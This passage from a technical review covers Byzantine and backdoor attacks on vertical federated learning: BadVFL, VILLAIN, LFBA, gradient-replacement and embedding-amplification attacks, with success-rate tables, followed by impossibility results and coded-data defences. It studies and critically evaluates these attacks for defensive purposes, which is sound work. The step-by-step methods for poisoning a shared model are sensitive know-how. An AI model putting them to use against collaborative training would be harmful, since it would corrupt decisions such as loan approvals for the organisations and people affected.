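Qiu and colleagues tested two changes to the model because they had few other defences to choose from. Encryption may hide the embeddings from the server at prediction time, and many detectors need a clean reference set, which the server can't assemble without the attacker's help.

Normalisation rescales every embedding so that no party can control the prediction by sending huge numbers. It also interferes with the slope estimates, because rescaling changes the effect of each small nudge. When the attacker held 10% of the bankruptcy features, normalisation cut its success rate from over 99% to 30%. When it held 30% of each MNIST image, the rate fell from 85% to zero. The attack still worked when the attacker held more than half of the features, probably because normalisation limits only the size of an embedding. A party with the most informative features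 can still send an embedding of ordinary size that points to the wrong class.

Dropout randomly switches off units in the top model so that it can't depend too heavily on any one of them. When the attacker held 30% of the features, dropout barely affected the attacks on bankruptcy and advert-click predictions. The replay attack even worked better with 90% of the units off, perhaps because dropout weakened the honest party's features as well. On the image datasets, dropout nearly stopped the generation attack, but only because the model's ordinary accuracy fell close to guessing, which also made the model useless.

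### Planting a backdoor without labels

A backdoor requires more work during training and less afterwards. The attacker chooses a trigger, which is a pattern in its features or embeddings, and trains the model to associate it with the target class. At prediction time, the attacker only has to present the trigger. In ordinary machine learning, an attacker can create this association by adding the trigger to some training samples and changing their labels, but a passive party has no labels to change.

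*Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* presented a way around this in 2020. The attacker needs to know one training sample from the target class. It records the gradient the active party returns for that sample. Whenever a sample with the trigger comes up, the attacker discards the correct gradient and updates its bottom model with the recorded one, multiplied by 10. In the loan example, the company would train its bottom model as if every customer with the trigger had repaid.

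In the 2020 experiment on NUS-WIDE, an honest party held the image features and the attacker held the text features. The trigger was a text feature that appeared in 152 of the 60,000 training samples. Of these, 125 showed animals and only three showed buildings, but the corrupted model gave "buildings" by far the highest score. The backdoor worked when the active party just added up the embeddings. When the active party trained its own top model, the backdoor failed on MNIST but still succeeded on NUS-WIDE.

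*BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) also corrupts the top model. The attacker starts with a small set of labelled samples, 40 for CIFAR-10. It behaves honestly for the first part of training, then trains a classifier on its embeddings of the labelled samples and uses it to guess the remaining labels. It picks a source class and a target class, say dogs and cats, and adds a small patch of pixels to its half of some dog pictures. It then alters its half of some cat pictures until their embeddings resemble those of the patched dogs. The server correctly labels these altered pictures as cats, so the top model learns to associate such embeddings with cats. At prediction time, the top model classifies a dog with the patch as a cat. Security researchers call this a clean-label attack because every training label remains correct.

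With two parties and 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, the results depended on how much of the target class the attacker altered:

| Share of target class altered | Attack success rate | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81% |
| 1% | 61% | 81% |
| 5% | 72% | 80% |
| 10% | 85% | 77% |
| 50% | 93% | 70% |

These runs used a randomly chosen pair of classes, airplanes and automobiles. When the attacker chose the two classes with the most similar embeddings, dogs and cats, the success rate at 5% rose from 72% to 84% with no loss of accuracy. Placing the patch where the stand-in classifier was most sensitive gave a success rate of 85%, compared with 62% for random placement.

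The attacker needs to start poisoning late enough to guess the labels well, but early enough for the top model to learn the false connection. Starting after 60 of the 100 rounds gave the 85% in the table, while starting after 10 rounds gave 35% and starting after 90 gave 37%.

Two related attacks differ mainly in where they put the trigger. VILLAIN, also from 2023, adds a fixed pattern of two positive and two negative values to the embedding. It needs one known sample of the target class and finds others by comparing gradients. LFBA (2025) puts its trigger in the raw features. Although its title includes "label-free", Zhao and colleagues count it among the attacks that must identify some samples of the target class, because it has to infer labels from the gradients and know which inferred group to target.

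### Attacking only at prediction time

A backdoor in horizontal learning has to be in the model because each participant later uses the model on its own, while an attacker in VFL takes part in every prediction. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is the Trigger Essential?* that the VFL attacker doesn't need a trigger and can train honestly, then attack once the model is in use.

The attacker records its own embeddings in the last round of training and knows the label of one sample per class. It uses these labelled samples to sort its embeddings into clusters, then multiplies the centre of the target class's cluster by an amplification factor. It adds a little random noise so that it doesn't send the same embedding every time, and sends the result in place of a customer's true embedding.

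Amplification matters because the top model in these experiments combines the parties' embeddings number by number. One embedding among four has limited influence, but tripling it lets the attacker match three honest parties. Liu and colleagues recommend an amplification factor slightly above the ratio of honest parties to attackers. The attack typically succeeds less often above about twice that ratio, partly because the exaggerated embedding starts to cause wrong predictions other than the target.

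With four passive parties, the attack succeeded on 93.97% of the manipulated samples on MNIST and 85.08% on CIFAR-10. Success fell as the number of parties grew, to 70.78% with 28 passive parties on MNIST and 54.25% with 32 on CINIC-10, a larger dataset of pictures similar to those in CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues divided the features among more passive parties, so the attacker's share shrank. Qiu and colleagues found instead that more parties help the attacker, but they held the attacker's share at 10% and split up the share of its strongest opponent.

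Liu and colleagues also tested the VILLAIN and BadVFL attacks. With two parties on MNIST, VILLAIN succeeded 98.66% of the time and BadVFL 94.93%. With four passive parties, those rates fell to 1.89% and 2.05%. The contrast may exaggerate how much protection a few extra parties offer. The active party in this design has labels but no features. If the two-party runs follow the same design, the single passive party supplied the top model's entire input, and an attacker in that position should nearly always succeed.

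Naseri and colleagues report a much higher success rate for BadVFL, 77.1% on CIFAR-10 with one attacker among ten parties. They gave the attacker four labels per class instead of one, altered 20% of the target class and let the attacker choose the easiest pair of classes. Liu and colleagues' attacker guessed only about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels correctly, too few for a backdoor that relies on inferred labels.

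On Criteo, a dataset of advert clicks, all the attacks in Liu and colleagues' comparison succeeded at least 99.9% of the time, even with three passive parties. These success rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because most of the models' mistakes were probably samples of the other class that they would have assigned to the target class without an attack. The models correctly classified over 99% of target-class samples in training, but their overall test accuracy was only about 77.5%.

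These comparisons separate the effects of attacking during training from those of attacking at prediction. With half of each CIFAR-10 image, Qiu and colleagues reached almost 60% attack success using false embeddings alone, and poisoning added at least 30 percentage points. Poisoning 1% of the target class and then showing only the noise pattern, without false embeddings, achieved almost nothing on CIFAR-10, but it succeeded on advert clicks and film reviews when the attacker held more than half of the features.

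An attacker can also gain influence in training without altering any data. Liu and colleagues let the attacker update its bottom model with larger steps than the other parties. Its embeddings then became informative sooner, and the top model came to rely on them. On CIFAR-10, raising the attacker's step size from 0.01 to 1 while the honest parties stayed at 0.01 increased the attack's success rate from 50.55% to 97.96%. When the honest parties used 1 and the attacker used 0.01, the rate was 2.51%. In a separate test, adding one layer to the attacker's bottom model raised the rate from 85.08% to 99.66%. The bank would have trouble objecting to either change, because it wants a partner with a better bottom model.

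### Attackers that work together

Several Byzantine parties can pool their features and their guesses about labels. In a test by Naseri and colleagues, two attackers among ten parties voted on the labels and split the pixel patch between them. Collusion raised the attack's success rate only from 77.1% to 78.2%. It mainly made the attack harder to notice by doing less damage to the model, whose ordinary accuracy fell from 84.1% without an attack to 80.3%, rather than to 77.5%.

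Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025) give collusion a larger role in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*. They consider networks of many devices, such as sensors or military drones, some of which an enemy has captured. The captured devices can exchange features only with their neighbours, because distance and poor radio links rule out some connections. Each trains a neural network to recognise the target class, using the features it has gathered and a set of samples with known labels. The devices then decide by majority vote which samples to poison, and either divide one large trigger among themselves or plant several small ones.

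The attackers do not use the server's gradients to guess labels, so the server can't defend itself by distorting those gradients. On five image datasets, Lee and colleagues report a success rate 30% higher than two earlier attacks achieved at similar ordinary accuracy. The success rate also rose when the attackers had more connections with one another. This result matters less for a loan consortium of three or four companies, because two colluding companies might already hold most of the features, and Qiu and colleagues' experiments suggest that they would then hardly need a backdoor.

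Zhao and colleagues tested pairs of attackers on NUSWIDE. Two attackers with the same target class were much more successful than one attacker, but two with different target classes interfered with each other.

### What the attacker would have to know

All these attackers know something about the labels or the model's predictions that a passive party normally doesn't. Zhao and colleagues define a realistic attacker as one that knows nothing about either. No existing backdoor attack is feasible for such an attacker.

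That standard is probably too strict for the loan example. The financial company would know that it is supplying data for credit decisions, and one of its employees may have repaid a loan from the bank, which would give it the single labelled customer that gradient replacement and VILLAIN require. Liu and colleagues add that parties commonly share a few training examples before they start. Obtaining labels for 1% of customers takes more effort, but Qiu and colleagues suggest that a financial firm could pose as an adviser and ask customers about their loans.

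Access to the model's probabilities is harder to justify. Qiu and colleagues argue that some parties need them to make their own decisions, and that a party's payment may depend on how much it improved the predictions. But the generation attack needs hundreds of predictions for chosen customers while the company varies its embedding. The bank decides when to request a prediction, so the company would have to persuade it to score the same customers repeatedly. The version that trains a stand-in on known labels avoids this problem, so it is the more plausible threat, although its success rates are lower.

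In their tests of nine backdoor attacks, Zhao and colleagues did give the attacker the knowledge it needs. HijackVFL is their name for Qiu and colleagues' attack. Their success rate counts all samples, including those that already belong to the target class. An attacker that sent only honest embeddings would therefore score 100% divided by the number of classes, on average over the possible targets. The table includes that baseline:

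| Dataset | Parties | Honest baseline | HijackVFL | BadVFL | VILLAIN | LFBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10.0% | 64.12% | 15.49% | 9.99% | 26.33% |
| Satellite | 16 | 25.0% | 38.93% | 7.92% | 15.10% | 21.08% |
| KUHAR | 2 | 5.6% | 7.82% | 5.31% | 0.04% | 7.86% |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 20.0% | 28.75% | 20.38% | 26.34% | 78.37% |
| Vehicle | 2 | 33.3% | 89.56% | 36.64% | 40.87% | 95.06% |
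| NUSWIDE | 5 | 50.0% | 96.30% | 49.86% | 55.27% | 98.36% |

BadVFL did little or no better than honest embeddings on every dataset, and VILLAIN beat them only slightly on three. An honest party would score the same 49.86% that BadVFL scored on NUSWIDE, so that figure doesn't show partial success. HijackVFL and LFBA worked on Vehicle and NUSWIDE, which have three and two classes respectively and so are closer to a loan decision than CIFAR-10 is.

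These results differ from those in the original papers partly because Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each attack. They argue that this is fair, since an active party wouldn't choose its model to suit an attacker. But they also had to rebuild several attacks without complete code, which may have caused some of the failures. The attacks are also unstable. In one run on Vehicle, the success rate of the BAEVFL attack fell from 100% to zero within two consecutive rounds of training and returned to 100% two rounds later, so a paper's result can depend on when training stopped.

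Accurate labels don't guarantee success either. On Vehicle, making LFBA's labels 20% less accurate lowered its success by more than 25 points, but on Satellite it failed even with perfect labels. Attacks that put the trigger in the embedding did better on Satellite than those that put it in the raw features, probably because the bottom model weakens a trigger in the features. Nearly all the attacks worked best when the target was the most common class, which would help a company selling loan approvals, since most borrowers repay.

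Zhao and colleagues sketch an attack that would need no labels. The company would sort its customers into clusters, plant a different trigger for each cluster and wait until the bank started using the model. It would then send the triggers one at a time and observe the effect of each, for instance by having an accomplice apply for a loan. They did not build this attack, and their tests suggest that it would be difficult, because several triggers in one model interfere with each other. When BackSplitVFL, which puts its triggers in the embeddings, had to work for every class of the Satellite data at once, it always succeeded for the most common class and never for the other three.

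## What a server can and cannot infer from conflicting features

A bank that receives a false embedding knows exactly what the company sent and needs to find out whether it is true, whereas a lieutenant who receives a false order in the Byzantine Generals Problem needs to find out what the commander told the other lieutenants.

### Agreement and truth

*On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) points out that machines can agree perfectly by always deciding the same preset value. Designers therefore add a validity condition, which ties the decision to what the participants propose. Under a common one, Strong Validity, if all honest participants propose the same value, they may decide only that value. But that value need not be true, and the condition is of little use in VFL, where honest parties have no reason to propose the same value.

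*Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, by Yin, Martin and colleagues, describes a replicated service in which one group of machines agrees on the order of requests and another carries them out. The design works as long as fewer than half of the machines that carry out requests are faulty, whereas earlier designs, which combined the two jobs, required fewer than a third to be faulty. Correct machines can outvote faulty ones because they all process the same requests and should all get the same answer. A trusted VFL server doesn't need the agreement group, since every message goes to one place. But it has no replicas whose answers it can compare, because only the company can compute the company's embedding.

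### Two reports that conflict

Suppose parties A and B each hold one yes-or-no feature, and a neutral server predicts the label. There are only two kinds of applicant. One kind has both features equal to 0 and the label 0, and the other has both features equal to 1 and the label 1. At most one party lies. The server receives 1 from A and 0 from B, which could have happened in two ways:

| Who lied | True features | A sends | B sends | Correct prediction |
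|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any fixed rule makes the same prediction in both and is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a server that predicts 1 with probability $p$ is wrong with probability $p$ when A lied and $1-p$ when B lied, and one of these is at least a half. Signatures don't help either, since each party would sign its own message in both cases.

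Outside knowledge helps the server only if the liar doesn't adapt its lies to the server's rule. If nine in ten applicants repay and both parties are equally likely to lie about any applicant, predicting 1 is right 90% of the time. But if A knows this rule, it can send 1 for every applicant who should be refused, and the server will approve them all.

Unlike a neutral party, the bank in the toy loan example knows that it isn't lying, so it would identify the company as the liar at once. But it would also have no use for the company, since its own feature already determines the label. The company is useful only if some applicants look the same to the bank and different to the company, and those are the applicants the company can misrepresent.

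If the company may send anything, no defence can guarantee more accuracy than the best model built on the bank's own records. The company could send the same embedding for every applicant, and the prediction would then depend on those records alone. The bank can guarantee this level of accuracy by ignoring what the company sends.

### Copies of a feature

When several parties hold the same feature, the server can detect lies by comparing their copies, and can sometimes correct them. To handle up to $f$ liars, it needs $f+1$ copies to detect a lie, since at least one copy is honest and will differ from a false one, and $2f+1$ copies to correct it by majority. With at most one liar, two copies are enough for detection and three for correction.

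Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, use this difference to reduce computation in ordinary distributed training. A master computer assigns each data point to $f+1$ workers and compares their gradients. It assigns the point to $f$ more workers only if the gradients differ. The majority gradient is then correct, and the master removes the workers that sent a different one.

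This scheme computes every gradient $f+1$ times, even when no worker sends false gradients. A version that needs less computation checks each round with probability $q$. A worker that sends false gradients with probability $p$ in each round then goes undetected for $t$ rounds with probability at most $(1-qp)^t$. With $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, the worker has at most a 0.6% chance of going undetected for 100 rounds. At the same $q$, if at most one worker can be faulty, at least 93% of the computed gradients would be used for training, on average.

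The master can do this because it owns the data and can give any data point to any worker. The bank can't give the company's stock records to another firm, so it can't order a second copy when it becomes suspicious.

If A's and B's features are independent, the server can neither detect nor correct a false report. All four combinations of 0 and 1 occur among honest reports, so the server has no reason to suspect a 1 from one party and a 0 from the other. The damage is greatest if the label is 1 exactly when the two features differ. Either party can then reverse every prediction by flipping its own feature, and the data still looks ordinary to the server.

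### Why a trusted server lowers the threshold

The generals need $3f+1$ participants, while a server with copies of the same feature needs only $2f+1$, because the generals must also establish who sent which message.

Suppose there are three parties, A, B and C, and C lies. With a trusted server, each party reports once, and two matching copies outvote a false one. Without a server, the parties have to collect one another's reports. If A holds 0 and B holds 1, C can send 0 to A and 1 to B, so A's majority vote gives 0 and B's gives 1. Comparing the reports they received doesn't resolve the conflict, just as it didn't for the three generals, so the parties need a fourth.

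The methods in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2020) assume a trusted server and $M>2f$. If $M>3f$, the parties can do without the server by sending every message through a Byzantine broadcast protocol, which ensures that all honest parties receive the same messages. Each party can then do the server's calculation itself.

Signatures prevent participants from misquoting each other, but they don't show whose value is right when their starting values differ. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) proves that Strong Validity requires $M>2f$ even with signatures. If half the participants propose 0 and the other half propose 1, nobody can tell which half is honest, just as the server couldn't choose between A and B.

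### Features that partly overlap

Parties that don't hold exact copies of one another's features may still be able to check one another. Suppose two hidden numbers, $u$ and $v$, describe an applicant, and four parties hold $u$, $v$, $u+v$ and $u-v$. For an applicant with $u=3$ and $v=1$, the honest reports are 3, 1, 4 and 2. The second party lies and reports 2 instead of 1.

The other three reports are consistent with $u=3$ and $v=1$. Any three reports that include the false one contradict each other, so the server can identify the liar and correct the value. Without the fourth party, the server receives 3, 2 and 4. It knows that at least one report is false because 3 plus 2 isn't 4, but dropping any one of them removes the contradiction, so it can't tell who lied. With only the first two parties, it receives 3 and 2, which could describe a real applicant, so it can't detect the lie.

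In general, suppose there are $k$ hidden numbers, each party reports one combination of them, and any $k$ honest reports determine all of them. The server then needs $2f+k$ parties to correct $f$ lies. If honest parties report exact copies, $k=1$ and the server needs $2f+1$ parties, as before. If all $M$ parties contribute independent information, $k=M$ and the server can't correct any lies.

Control engineers study the same problem in machines whose sensors an attacker may have hacked. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, model such a machine by

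$$x(t+1)=Ax(t),\qquad y(t)=Cx(t)+a(t),$$

leaving out known control inputs. Here $x$ is the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and $y$ contains the sensor readings. The matrices $A$ and $C$ describe how the state changes and what each sensor measures. The attack $a$ can take any value on up to $f$ sensors and is zero on the rest.

A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state, and $2f$-sparse observable if it remains observable after any $2f$ sensors are removed. Shoukry and Tabuada prove that the readings determine the true state despite $f$ attacked sensors if and only if the system is $2f$-sparse observable.

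The factor of 2 comes from comparing two possible attacks. Suppose two different states could produce the same readings, each with $f$ hacked sensors. Together, the two attacks involve at most $2f$ sensors. All the other sensors are honest in both cases and give the same readings, so the server can't use them to tell the two states apart. Removing the sensors involved in the attacks would therefore leave an unobservable system. The server has to allow for $f$ hacked sensors and also for $f$ honest sensors that an attack can make look hacked.

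A server can cross-check data about a machine more easily than data about a loan applicant. Two readings from a position sensor also give the machine's speed, so one sensor can provide several checks. A loan applicant may apply only once, and no physical law relates their savings to their share trading.

These exact results also assume noise-free readings, as *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes. With ordinary business data, a conflict rarely proves that a party lied. Suppose two parties' yes-or-no features agree for 90% of applicants when both are honest, and one party falsifies a random 1% of its values. The reports then conflict for 10.8% of applicants, and only one in twelve of those conflicts involves a lie.

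### Redundancy in training

Gupta and Vaidya's 2020 work gives the corresponding condition for training. Each party $m$ has a cost function $Q_m(x)$, which measures how badly a model with parameters $x$ fits its data. The aim is to minimise the total cost of the honest parties. The parties satisfy $2f$-redundancy if, for every two groups $S_1$ and $S_2$ of $M-2f$ parties,

$$\bigcap_{m\in S_1}\arg\min_x Q_m(x)\;=\;\bigcap_{m\in S_2}\arg\min_x Q_m(x)\;\neq\;\emptyset,$$

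where $Q_m$ is the party's true cost function, whatever it reports. In words, the members of any such group have at least one best model in common, and every group has the same best models. For convex, differentiable costs and $M>2f$, Gupta and Vaidya prove that an algorithm can always reach the honest optimum if and only if this condition holds.

For example, suppose three parties, at most one of them lying, report the costs $(x-2)^2$, $(x-2)^2$ and $(x-5)^2$, and the server should find the $x$ that minimizes the honest parties' total cost. The answer is 2 if the third party lied, 3.5 if the first lied, and 3 if nobody lied. The server can't choose between these answers unless it knows that the honest parties' costs are all minimized at the same $x$.

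When the condition holds, the server can search for a group of $M-f$ parties where one model is best for every subgroup of $M-2f$ parties. At least one of these subgroups is entirely honest, so that model is also the honest optimum. With 20 parties, five of them Byzantine, the server might have to examine 15,504 groups with 3,003 subgroups each. VFL has few parties, so the search would be short, but its parties rarely meet the condition.

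A weaker guarantee holds for parties that don't meet this condition, provided costs are never negative. The server can find the group of $M-f$ parties that can reach the lowest total cost and use the model that achieves it. Summed over all but at most $f$ of the honest parties, the cost of this model is no higher than the lowest total cost that any model achieves over all the honest parties. The server may therefore disregard up to $f$ honest parties, and in VFL these may hold the features that matter most.

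*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) reports that noise makes exact redundancy hard to achieve in practice. Researchers have therefore relaxed the condition to $(2f,\epsilon)$-redundancy, which allows a small error $\epsilon$. According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021), this condition is necessary and sufficient for a deterministic algorithm to get close to the true optimum.

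Horizontal learning can meet these conditions fairly naturally. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes that $2f$-redundancy holds trivially when all parties draw their data from the same distribution. In VFL, a party doesn't have its own cost function for the whole model, because each customer's loss depends on every party's embeddings. Gupta and Vaidya's theorem therefore doesn't apply directly, but similar reasoning shows that a server can always predict correctly despite $f$ lying parties only if the features of any $M-2f$ parties are enough to determine the label.

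Suppose two applicants with different labels have the same features at $M-2f$ parties and differ only at the other $2f$. The server could receive the same messages whether $f$ of those $2f$ parties lie about the first applicant or the other $f$ lie about the second.

The condition is also sufficient if the server knows which combinations of features can occur. The server can look for a possible applicant who fits at least $M-f$ of the reports. At least $M-2f$ of those reports are honest, so this applicant matches the real one at that many parties and must have the same label.

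With three parties and one liar, $M-2f$ is one, so each party's features would have to determine the label on their own, and the bank would need no partners. With two parties and one liar, $M-2f$ is zero, so the server would have to determine the label without any features.

Companies usually look for partners whose features differ from their own. Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, note that partners' features often complement each other and that two-party VFL is the most common kind. To see how real data overlap, they sampled pairs of databases from WikiDBs, a collection of 100,000 databases built from Wikidata, and treated each database as a party. Among the pairs they could connect through shared columns, directly or through other databases, 25.4% had no column in common, and another 70.9% shared columns but had no exactly matching records.

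These figures suggest that ready-made copies are rare, but they are weaker evidence about redundancy in general. They come from Wikidata tables, not company records, and two different columns, such as income and rent, may still predict each other.

### What labels add

During training, the bank has labels that the company can't falsify. In the earlier example, the label acts as a trusted extra copy of the feature, so if A sends 1, B sends 0 and the label is 0, the server knows that A lied.

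When the features are less closely related, the server can run the test over many customers. It can train a small classifier on one party's embeddings or measure how much the loss rises without them. Qiu and colleagues describe performance during training as the usual indicator of whether participants are honest.

This indicator measures how useful the embeddings are, not whether they are true. Tasneem's attacker swapped whole clusters of customers, and the false embeddings still predicted the labels in training. An honest company with uninformative features may also look just like one that sends noise. If the label is 1 exactly when two independent, evenly split features differ, neither feature predicts it alone, so testing the two parties one at a time would make both look suspicious even if they are honest. Rare lies are also hard to detect. The 50 images that Qiu and colleagues poisoned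 in CIFAR-10 were 0.1% of the training set, too few to change the average loss much.

A company can behave honestly throughout training and start lying with the first real applicant. The bank has no label at prediction time, and it later learns whether the applicant repaid only if it granted the loan. Defaults may eventually expose a company that makes bad applicants look good, but if the company makes good applicants look bad, the bank rejects them and never learns that they would have repaid.

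As future work, Qiu and colleagues suggest fixing a centre for each class of embeddings during training and rejecting any later embedding that lies too far from it. This might catch exaggerated embeddings, but probably not their replay attack, which sends a real customer's embedding from the target class.

### The Two Generals Paradox

Qiu and colleagues compare the two-party problem to the Two Generals Paradox, which they call an unsolvable special case of the Byzantine Generals Problem. In the paradox, two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy and can win only by attacking together. They communicate by messenger, but the enemy may capture the messengers. If one general proposes an attack at dawn, he doesn't know whether his message arrived. The other can send a confirmation, but then he doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and so on.

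Adding more confirmations never solves the problem. The sender of the last confirmation sees the same thing whether or not it arrives, so he must act the same way in both cases. The plan must therefore also work without that message, and the same argument applies to each earlier message until none are left. *Common knowledge revisited* states as a theorem that under any correct protocol, neither general ever attacks.

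Both generals are loyal. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* describes them as members of one team playing against nature, which controls the messages. A reliable telephone line would solve their problem. The bank and the company may already have a reliable connection, but that doesn't stop the company from lying. The bank also doesn't need to coordinate an action with the company, since it makes the loan decision alone.

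The paradox isn't a special case of the problem that Lamport and colleagues defined, either. They assume that every message arrives correctly, and they call their problem trivial for two generals because the one lieutenant obeys whatever order the commander sends him. But Lamport later wrote that he took the idea of the generals from the older paradox and added the traitors.

Like the example of A and B, they also rely on the argument that someone who sees the same messages in two situations has to act the same way in both. Qiu and colleagues are therefore right that a neutral server can't tell which of two conflicting parties lied, but adding parties doesn't necessarily help. If ten parties have independent features, the server still can't detect a lie, and a third party helps only if its features overlap with those of the other two.

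## Proofs for linear models: coded data and dual optimisation

A server can correct false reports only if the honest ones overlap, and features in VFL rarely overlap enough. Two kinds of method change the problem in ways that allow proofs. Coding methods give every participant overlapping pieces of the data before training. Dual methods rewrite the training problem so that all parties work on one shared list of numbers, which makes rules such as the median usable again. Most of the proofs cover linear models, in which each party's bottom model is a weighted sum of its features and the top model adds the parties' outputs.

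### Training with the columns split among workers

*Data Encoding for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization* (Data, Song and Diggavi, 2019) describes a way to protect a training job that a server spreads over $M$ worker machines, of which up to $f$ are corrupt. Let $X$ be a table with one row per customer and one column per feature, and let $w$ be the model's weights. The vector $Xw$ contains every customer's score.

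Without protection, the server cuts the table into blocks of columns, as in VFL. Worker $m$ stores the block $X_m$, looks after the matching weights $w_m$ and sends the server $X_m w_m$, its contribution to the scores. The rest follows the training step from the loan example, with all the customers in one batch. The server, which has the labels, adds up the contributions and returns $\phi'(Xw)$, the list of slopes of the loss for the customers' scores, and each worker updates its weights:

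$$w_m \leftarrow w_m-\alpha X_m^{\top}\phi'(Xw),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size.

To save time, the workers can update only some of their weights in each round, which is called coordinate descent. In the method by Data and colleagues, every worker updates a few weights, because if the server picked a few workers instead, it might pick only corrupt ones.

A single corrupt worker can control the result, as with plain averaging in HFL. If it adds an error $e$ of its choice to its contribution, the server computes the slopes from $Xw+e$.

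### Finding the false answers

Data and colleagues prevent this by encoding the table before training. They group the customers into blocks of $M-2f$. For each block, every worker stores one weighted sum of the customers' complete records, with different weights for each worker. When a worker multiplies its stored row by $w$, it gets the sum of the customers' scores, weighted the same way as their records.

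With four workers and one liar, each block has two customers. Suppose their true scores are 2 and 1:

| Worker | Stored row | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Record 2 minus twice record 1 | −3 |
| 3 | Record 1 minus twice record 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Record 2 | 1 |

These combinations pass two checks whatever the scores are. The four answers add up to zero, and so do the answers multiplied by their workers' numbers ($2-6+0+4=0$). If worker 3 sends 5 instead of 0, the first sum becomes 5, which is the size of the error, and the second becomes 15. Dividing 15 by 5 gives 3, the number of the worker that sent the wrong answer. The server discards that answer and reads the scores from workers 1 and 4.

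To find up to $f$ liars, the server needs $2f$ checks. Write $u$ for a block's true scores, $S$ for the encoding and $e$ for the errors, with at most $f$ non-zero entries. The checks form a matrix $F$ with $FS=0$, so

$$F(Su+e)=Fe.$$

The true scores drop out, leaving only the errors. The rows of $F$ are successive powers of $M$ different numbers, so $Fe$ determines $e$ completely. The server adds the blocks' check results together with random coefficients so that it can run the search once for all blocks. With probability one, every worker that lied in any block still shows up in the total. After removing the liars, the server can recover a block from any $M-2f$ of the remaining answers.

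The scheme works only if $M>2f$, because each block must contain at least one customer. With $M=2f+1$, every block is a single customer and every worker stores a scaled copy of the whole table, which gives the $2f+1$ copies that a majority vote needs. Data and colleagues note that no other method can compute the gradient correctly either when half the workers are corrupt.

### Encoding the weights

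The workers also update the model, so corrupt ones could return false weights. Data and colleagues therefore give each worker a second table, in which every column is a weighted sum of $M-2f$ features. Worker $i$ doesn't store part of $w$ directly but an encoded version, $v_i=S_iw$, in which each number mixes $M-2f$ of the weights. A round of training has five steps:

1. The server sends the workers the latest changes to $w$.
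2. Each worker multiplies its first table by these changes and returns the result. The server removes the false answers and brings $Xw$ up to date.
3. The server computes $\phi'(Xw)$ and sends it to the workers, along with the positions to update.
4. Each worker uses its second table to update those positions of $v_i$ and returns them.
5. The server removes the false answers again and decodes the new weights.

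This works because the encoding is linear:

$$S_iw-\alpha S_iX^{\top}\phi'(Xw)=S_i\big(w-\alpha X^{\top}\phi'(Xw)\big).$$

Taking a step on the encoded weights therefore gives the same result as taking an ordinary step and then encoding the weights. After any number of rounds, the server has exactly the model it would have reached with honest workers. The proof requires no statistical assumptions about the data or the attack, whereas the guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean depend on how the honest data are distributed.

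### What the code costs

Each of the two tables takes $M/(M-2f)$ times as much space as the original, so the workers together store $2M/(M-2f)$ times the original data. With 15 workers, five of them Byzantine, the total is six times the original, and each worker stores the equivalent of 40% of the dataset. Plain copying would take $2f+1=11$ times the original space. The saving is much greater in large systems. With 1,000 workers, 100 of them Byzantine, coding takes 2.5 times the original space, compared with 201 times for copying.

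The code saves no storage over copying in groups as small as most VFL federations. With one corrupt worker among four, it stores four times the original data, while copying stores three times. With one corrupt worker among six, the two methods need the same storage. Coding also needs more storage than copying when nearly half the workers are corrupt. With seven corrupt workers among 15, it needs 30 times the original space, and copying needs 15 times.

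Encoding takes about $1+2f$ times as long as handing out the data, or 11 times with $f=5$ Byzantine workers. In the sparse form of the code, $2f$ of the workers store mixed records, and preparing each of their tables takes a full pass through the data. The other $M-2f$ workers store plain records and share one more pass. Encoding happens only once, and adding a new customer later takes no more work than including that customer at the start. The code also reduces some of the traffic during training, because each worker reports one number per block instead of one per customer. With 15 workers, five of them Byzantine, each worker reports a fifth as many numbers.

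Data and colleagues timed linear regression on synthetic data with 20,000 samples and 22,000 features. They simulated 15 workers on a desktop computer, and the corrupt ones added large random errors. The table gives the seconds per round for the slowest worker and for the server:

| Corrupt workers | Storage factor | Worker, all weights | Server, all weights | Worker, 10% of weights | Server, 10% of weights |
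|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.121 | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 0.294 | 0.083 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 0.893 | 0.123 | 0.021 | 0.072 |

Updating a tenth of the weights cut the workers' time per round by about 95%, but updating every weight once then takes ten rounds. With five liars, those ten rounds take 0.45 seconds in total, compared with 0.38 seconds for a single round that updates everything. In Data and colleagues' figures, the server took between a seventh and a half of the workers' time when all the weights changed, and several times longer than the workers when a tenth of them did. These figures don't support their description of the server's time as orders of magnitude below the workers'.

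When the number of liars rises from one to six, the storage factor rises a little over fourfold, while the workers' time rises eighteenfold. Limited memory may explain part of the difference. At eight bytes per number, the encoded data for six liars take about 35 gigabytes, and the computer had 16 gigabytes of memory. The measurements also exclude network delays and include no unprotected run for comparison.

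### Why the code doesn't stop a dishonest owner

The proof allows the attacker to corrupt different workers in every round, but not to change the data they store. Data and colleagues explain that an attacker who could also change the stored data would eventually corrupt all of it and make any defence impossible.

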